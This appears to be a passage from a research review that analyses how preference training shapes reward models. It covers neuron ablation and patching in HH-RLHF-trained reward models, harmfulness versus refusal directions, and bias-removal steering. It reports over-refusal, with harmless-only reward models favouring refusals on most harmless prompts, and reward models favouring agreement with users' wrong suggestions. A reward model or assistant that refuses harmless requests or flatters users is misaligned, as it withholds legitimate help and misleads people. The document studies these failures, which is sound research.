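Within each model, accuracy fell by almost the same amount whichever features the researchers suppressed. The most likely cause is therefore the reconstruction, which drops everything the dictionary doesn't represent, although the suppressed sets may also overlap. A second repair method supports this explanation. It leaves the hidden state unchanged and uses the features only to calculate a correction to the final score. For the harmlessness pairs, this method kept accuracy on RewardBench 2 within 0.6 points of the unmodified model's.

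Suppressing a safety feature this way could thus cause a large change in reward that has little to do with safety. Adding the reconstruction error x − x̂ back to the altered state would avoid most of this problem, and suppressing an equal number of random features would measure how much of it remained.

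## Reward models trained on different preferences, and interventions on their neurons

Public reward models usually differ in starting model, data and training settings at once, so a difference between two of them is hard to attribute to preferences alone. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, avoided this problem by training their own from a fixed starting model, varying the preference data to test what preference training induces. They then intervened on the neurons of the finished models to test what the reward depends on.

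### One starting model, three sets of preferences

Tanwar and Atanasova trained *helpful-only* models on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, *harmless-only* models on the harmlessness part, and *mixed* models on both. They started from three sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and three sizes of SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each combination with three random seeds, which gave 54 reward models. All six language models had only been pretrained, and GPT-2's training text predates chatbot conversations, so it should contain little that came from alignment.

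Training used the Bradley-Terry loss and updated every weight. Each trained model correctly ranked between 64% and 75% of held-out comparisons for the kind of preference it was trained on.

The two parts of HH-RLHF also differ in size and subject, so a harmless-only model was trained on fewer pairs and different prompts, as well as different judgments. The study has no models trained on shuffled labels to control for this.

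### Preferring refusals whether or not the prompt is harmful

RM-Bench includes harmful prompts, where the right response is a refusal, and prompts that only sound alarming, where it is a helpful answer. The harmless-only models ranked the responses correctly for 97.39% of the harmful prompts but only 11.56% of the alarming-sounding ones. The helpful-only models showed the opposite pattern. For example, those built on GPT-2 large scored 4.23% on the harmful prompts and 94.48% on the alarming-sounding ones.

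Each XSTest pair in RewardBench contrasts a refusal with a helpful answer, which makes this pattern easier to interpret. The harmless-only models were right on 5.76% of the harmless XSTest prompts, so they must have scored the refusal higher on the other 94.24%. The table converts all the XSTest accuracies in this way to show the percentage of prompts on which the refusal scored higher.

| Reward models | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Difference |
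|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless-only | 98.67 | 94.24 | 4.43 |
| Helpful-only | 11.51 | 8.64 | 2.87 |
| Mixed | 86.08 | 36.09 | 49.99 |

A reward that tracked harm would favour refusals on the harmful prompts and answers on the harmless ones. The harmless-only reward favours refusals on almost all prompts, so these models seem to have learned more about refusal than about harm from the harmlessness comparisons. Favouring refusals can keep the training loss low when refusals are rarely the rejected response, as is probably true in conversations meant to provoke a model.

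The helpfulness comparisons presumably include many in which an evasive reply loses. Models trained on both kinds of comparison therefore need some information about the prompt, and the mixed models' rewards depend on it, with a difference of 50 points. Alarming words alone can't easily explain this difference, because XSTest's harmful prompts are close variants of its harmless ones. But the mixed models gave refusals the higher reward for 87.00% of the offensive requests in RewardBench and only 41.56% of the dangerous ones, so what they detect in a prompt corresponds poorly to harm in general.

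The harmless-only models may reward something broader than refusal. One part of RewardBench pairs GPT-4 Turbo's answers to ordinary instructions with answers from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. The harmless-only models ranked the GPT-4 Turbo answer higher only 17.83% of the time. Few of those answers can be refusals, so these models probably also reward brevity or a lack of detail.

### What joint training cost

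Tanwar and Atanasova argue that the two objectives interfere with each other when a model learns both. Their evidence includes a measure they call behavioural retention. They take all test items that the helpful-only or the harmless-only model ranked correctly and compute the share that the mixed model also ranked correctly. That share averages 0.62 on harmlessness tasks and 0.57 on helpfulness tasks.

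Retention is misleading for refusals. One specialised model nearly always favours the refusal and the other nearly always favours the answer, so at least one of them is right about almost every pair, whatever they have learned. Retention is therefore close to the mixed model's accuracy. On the harmful XSTest prompts, retention is 0.864 and accuracy is 86.1%. The average of accuracy on harmful and accuracy on harmless XSTest prompts is 75.0% for the mixed models, 52.2% for the harmless-only models and 51.4% for the helpful-only models. On this task, joint training taught the models to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, which neither kind of specialised model had learned to do.

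Interference is more plausible on several tests where the worse answer is superficially attractive. The harmless-only models did much better on these tests than the helpful-only ones, but the mixed models kept little of that advantage, with retention around 0.25. The mixed models' scores were also closer to zero than the specialised models' scores, even for pairs they ranked correctly.

### Selecting neurons by their average activation

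Each layer of these networks contains a feed-forward block made up of thousands of units called neurons. For each token, a neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the hidden state. Tanwar and Atanasova scored each neuron j by its average activation over a dataset:

sⱼ = average of aⱼ(x) over all texts x

For the harmless-only models, they averaged over the harmlessness data and called the top 10% of neurons harmlessness-oriented. They selected helpfulness-oriented neurons in the same way from the helpful-only models.

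A neuron can activate strongly without being specific to one kind of text. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 5 for every refusal and every harmful answer, while neuron B has an activation of 1 for refusals and 0 for harmful answers. If the two kinds of text are equally common, A scores 5 and B scores 0.5, so the method would select A even though only B distinguishes refusals from harmful answers.

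Tanwar and Atanasova compared the highly active neurons with random neurons and with neurons whose activations differed most from those in the starting model. Zeroing the highly active neurons reduced accuracy most. This comparison favours the highly active neurons, because zeroing a neuron changes the hidden state in proportion to its activation. A fairer control would use neurons that are in the same layers and equally active, but respond alike to safe and unsafe text.

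They also measured how much activations differ between the chosen and rejected answers in a pair. Depending on the starting model, the typical difference was 1.5 to 2.1 times as large in the harmless-only models as in the helpful-only ones. They considered these differences small and concluded that mostly the same neurons process both answers. Ranking individual neurons by this difference would have come closer to finding those that separate safe from unsafe answers.

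### Setting the neurons to zero

Zeroing the harmlessness-oriented neurons in the harmless-only models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by an average of 12 to 13 points. Zeroing the helpfulness-oriented neurons in the helpful-only models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by about 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that each group of neurons promotes its own objective and often suppresses the other.

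The average for the harmless-only models combines drops in accuracy of 22 to 30 points on six tasks with gains of 25 and 27 points on the two tasks where the right response is a helpful answer. It also combines very different models. The table shows the harmless-only models' accuracy on XSTest before and after the intervention, in per cent.

| Starting model | Harmful prompts, before | Harmful prompts, after | Harmless prompts, before | Harmless prompts, after |
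|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 97.8 | 94.6 | 6.7 | 14.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 99.6 | 39.4 | 6.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-2 large | 99.4 | 98.7 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| SmolLM2 135M | 97.4 | 72.7 | 8.3 | 31.6 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 98.1 | 58.9 | 6.0 | 42.7 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 99.8 | 62.8 | 4.4 | 32.1 |

The intervention barely affected GPT-2 large and had a small effect on GPT-2 small. Averaged over all six models, the refusal still scored higher on 71% of harmful prompts and 67% of harmless ones. The difference between the two kinds of prompt was about 4 points both before and after the intervention. In these models, the neurons seem to support a general preference for refusals, with no sign that they help to detect harm.

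Tanwar and Atanasova zeroed the neurons in the mixed models that were most active on both kinds of data, and the difference fell from 50 points to 13. This could mean that the reward depends on information about harm that passes through these neurons, but general damage to the network would have the same effect.

General damage could explain many of the other results too. If an intervention turned the scores into noise, accuracy on pairs of answers would approach 50% on every task, so it would rise wherever the model had done worse than chance. In the helpful-only models, accuracy moved closer to 50% on all twelve helpfulness tasks that use pairs. An improvement on the opposing objective is therefore weak evidence that the neurons had suppressed it. The clearest exception is GPT-2 medium, whose accuracy on XSTest went well past 50% in both columns. The intervention therefore reversed its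 preference, which noise alone would not do.

Zeroing can damage a network because it may push activations outside their normal range. Neuron A from the example always has an activation of 5, and later layers have adapted to that constant. Setting it to zero disturbs the network's processing of every text, even though the neuron carries no information about how texts differ. A common alternative, mean ablation, replaces each activation with the neuron's average. This changes nothing for neuron A, and for neuron B it removes only the part that varies between texts.

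Tanwar and Atanasova tried both zeroing and mean ablation on HH-RLHF test comparisons. Before either intervention, the harmless-only models ranked about 70 to 74% of held-out comparisons correctly. After zeroing, they scored between 49% and 68%. After mean ablation, five of the six scored between 68% and 79%, about as well as before, and the sixth scored 22%. One group of mixed models scored 6.7% after mean ablation, so their rankings were almost completely reversed. Because the results of mean ablation varied so much across models and seeds, they used zeroing for everything else.

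These erratic results are a good reason to distrust mean ablation here, but they don't make zeroing more reliable. If the five intact models are representative, zeroing did most of its harm by removing a constant, and the reward models could rank the answers without the variation in these neurons. Replacing the activations with those from another text of the same kind would keep them in a realistic range and might settle the question.

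### Neurons shared between the objectives

To measure overlap, Tanwar and Atanasova divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one of them. The harmlessness-oriented and helpfulness-oriented sets overlapped by about 50%. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%, so the overlap isn't due to chance or to the layers alone. (The paper also puts the shared neurons at under 5% of the total. Two sets of 10% each that overlap by half would share 6.7%, so the two figures do not fit together.)

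The overlap may simply come from the shared starting model, GPT-2. A neuron that was highly active in GPT-2 before preference training probably remained so after either kind of training. GPT-2's most active neurons would therefore be a better comparison than random ones.

Zeroing the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the neurons found only in the harmlessness-oriented set lowered it by 1.2 and 0.8 points. Tanwar and Atanasova infer that the shared neurons are critical to the mixed models' behaviour. But the shared set is probably larger, and its neurons are among the most active in both kinds of specialised model, so zeroing them would disrupt the mixed models more, whatever those neurons represent.

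The harmlessness-only neurons had a small average effect, but the effect went in opposite directions on harmful and harmless prompts. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the mixed models' accuracy on harmful XSTest prompts from 87.3% to 82.3% and raised it on harmless ones from 62.3% to 68.5%. On RM-Bench, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.1% on harmful prompts and rose from 55.3% to 65.0% on harmless ones. Noise would have lowered all four figures towards 50%, so these neurons seem to push the reward towards refusals. The effect was at least as large on harmless prompts as on harmful ones, which also suggests that the neurons track refusal more than harm.

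### Patching activations between reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova also replaced activations in the mixed models with those of the specialised models on the same text. This makes sense only because the models share a starting point, so a neuron in one model has a recognisable counterpart in the others.

For each task, they patched the mixed model once from the helpful-only model and once from the harmless-only model. They recorded +1 if both patches changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. The scores should be positive if the shared neurons represent something both objectives need, and negative if the two kinds of training gave those neurons conflicting roles.

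| Patched neurons | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.500 | −0.039 |
| Random, compared with shared | 0.375 | 0.088 |
| Found in only one set | 0.375 | 0.029 |
| Random, compared with unshared | 0.000 | 0.019 |

If every case scored either +1 or −1, an average of −0.5 would mean that the patches had opposite effects in three-quarters of cases. The patching result is better evidence of dependence than zeroing, because patched activations come from a working network and random neurons gave a positive score. It supports the claim that the mixed reward depends on activations that the two kinds of preference training changed in conflicting ways.

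The evidence is limited to the harmlessness tasks, because the score for helpfulness is close to zero. The score also depends only on the direction of each change, so a shift of 0.1 points counts as much as one of 20. Since the specialised models differ mainly in whether they favour refusals, opposite effects on refusal tasks do not show that the shared neurons represent harm.

### Late layers and the missing comparison with the starting model

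Tanwar and Atanasova divided each network into thirds and found that most of the selected neurons were in the last third. They suggest that later layers represent more abstract features. But if activations are generally larger in later layers, selecting neurons by raw activation would favor the last third for any dataset.

Large contributions can also be a poor guide to what the score depends on, as *reward-lens* found for one safety pair. The paper's average rank correlation between a component's contribution and the effect of patching it was −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM. Even so, the last layer's feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs on every quality tested.

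Tanwar and Atanasova used the starting models only to find the neurons whose activations had changed most. They did not test whether the starting models already separated harmful from harmless prompts, or refusals from helpful answers. Their study is strong evidence that the preference data determine what the reward favours. With the same starting models, the refusal scored higher on 11.5% of harmful XSTest prompts after one kind of training and on 98.7% after the other. But as in the two-feature example, training could produce such a reversal by changing the weights on existing features.

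Probing these 54 models and their six starting models at every layer would be a good test of inducement. If the helpful-only models separated harmful from harmless prompts as well as the mixed models did, harmlessness preferences could not be the cause of the separation. The test would take little compute because the models are small, but the results might not hold for reward models with billions of parameters.

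### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

Research on chat models suggests how to tell a harm dimension from a refusal dimension. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B. They took hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it, just before the answer begins. Without those formatting tokens, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful instructions dropped from 96.0% to 58.9%, which suggests that much of the decision to refuse forms at those tokens.

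The model usually refuses harmful instructions and accepts harmless ones, so they studied the exceptions, which were harmful instructions that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused. For each position, they computed the average hidden state of refused harmful instructions and that of accepted harmless ones, then checked which average was closer to the hidden states of the exceptions. At the end of the instruction, these states mostly grouped by harmfulness, but just before the answer they grouped by whether the model refused.

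The difference of means at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference just before the answer gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Zhao and colleagues then steered the models by adding one of the directions to the hidden states of harmless instructions. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to as much as 94%, and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

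Both directions can cause refusals, so refusal rates alone cannot distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to each instruction, asking whether the instruction could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". The models normally replied "No" for harmless instructions. Adding the harmfulness direction changed many of these replies to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Because the two directions changed the replies differently, they probably represent different things.

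In a reward model, the hidden state at the end of the prompt cannot depend on the answer, so a researcher could fit a harmfulness direction there from harmful and harmless prompts. They could fit a refusal direction at the end of the answer, from refusals and helpful answers to the same prompts. If Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed models use harmfulness to score answers, adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless prompt's hidden state should raise the score of a refusal relative to that of a helpful answer. It should make little difference in the harmless-only models, which favour the refusal anyway. Nobody appears to have published this experiment.

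Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful instructions. The model began to accept such instructions, but their measure of harmfulness, taken at the end of the instruction, hardly changed. Preference training might similarly change how harmfulness affects the reward without changing how the network represents harmfulness, although preference training involves far more data than this fine-tuning did.

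They also fitted separate harmfulness and refusal directions for different kinds of harm in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with the harmfulness directions for other kinds of harm. The refusal direction for the same category had an average of 0.89 with the other refusal directions. Refusal looks more like a single dimension than harm does, so a researcher who fits one safety direction to many kinds of harm, with refusals as the safe examples, may mostly be measuring refusal.

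### Interventions on larger reward models

Researchers have intervened on the hidden states of reward models with 8 billion parameters, but mainly to remove other biases. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to stop six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B from favouring answers with Markdown formatting, such as bold text and lists. They wrote 500 answers in both formatted and plain versions, averaged the difference between the two versions' hidden states at each targeted layer, and subtracted this average from the hidden states of new texts.

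The vector came from texts that differed only in formatting, but subtracting it greatly reduced accuracy on RM-Bench's safety pairs in most of the models. Accuracy was originally between 83.5% and 96.5%, and fell to between 44% and 55% in five of the six models and to 84.7% in the sixth. Sun and colleagues attribute the fall to formatting being entangled with content. The method may be equally responsible, because it subtracts the whole vector from every text, including texts with no formatting to remove. Even a large fall in safety accuracy does not show that an intervention removed a safety dimension, so the comparison with a random direction matters.

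Zeroing ten formatting features identified by sparse autoencoders changed safety accuracy by at most 1.5 points. The autoencoders were built for the pretrained Llama model, and they reconstructed the reward models' hidden states well up to layer 9 but much worse above it. Sun and colleagues suggest that reward training changed the upper layers more. However, some of the reward models started from the instruction-tuned Llama, so instruction tuning could account for part of the change.

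A gentler method removes only a hidden state's component along one direction. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, applied it to the last layer of five reward models. For a direction p of length 1, the new hidden state is h − (p · h)p, so the new score is

w · h − (p · h)(w · p)

The score changes only if the reward head has a component along the direction p. Intervening on the directions for length and expressions of uncertainty reduced the corresponding biases, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point.

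The method did not work for agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggestion to questions that a reward model could answer correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still favoured agreeing with it 24 to 63% of the time. Removing the agreement direction could not lower this rate without reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other problems.

Refusal poses the same difficulty. Just as agreement is good when the user is right, refusal is good when the prompt is harmful, so a direction that represents only refusal cannot separate good refusals from bad ones. Fein and colleagues did not test a safety direction, and nobody appears to have published an experiment that steers harmfulness and refusal separately in larger Bradley-Terry reward models. The nearest result is the small test in *SAFER* that amplified a single refusal feature.
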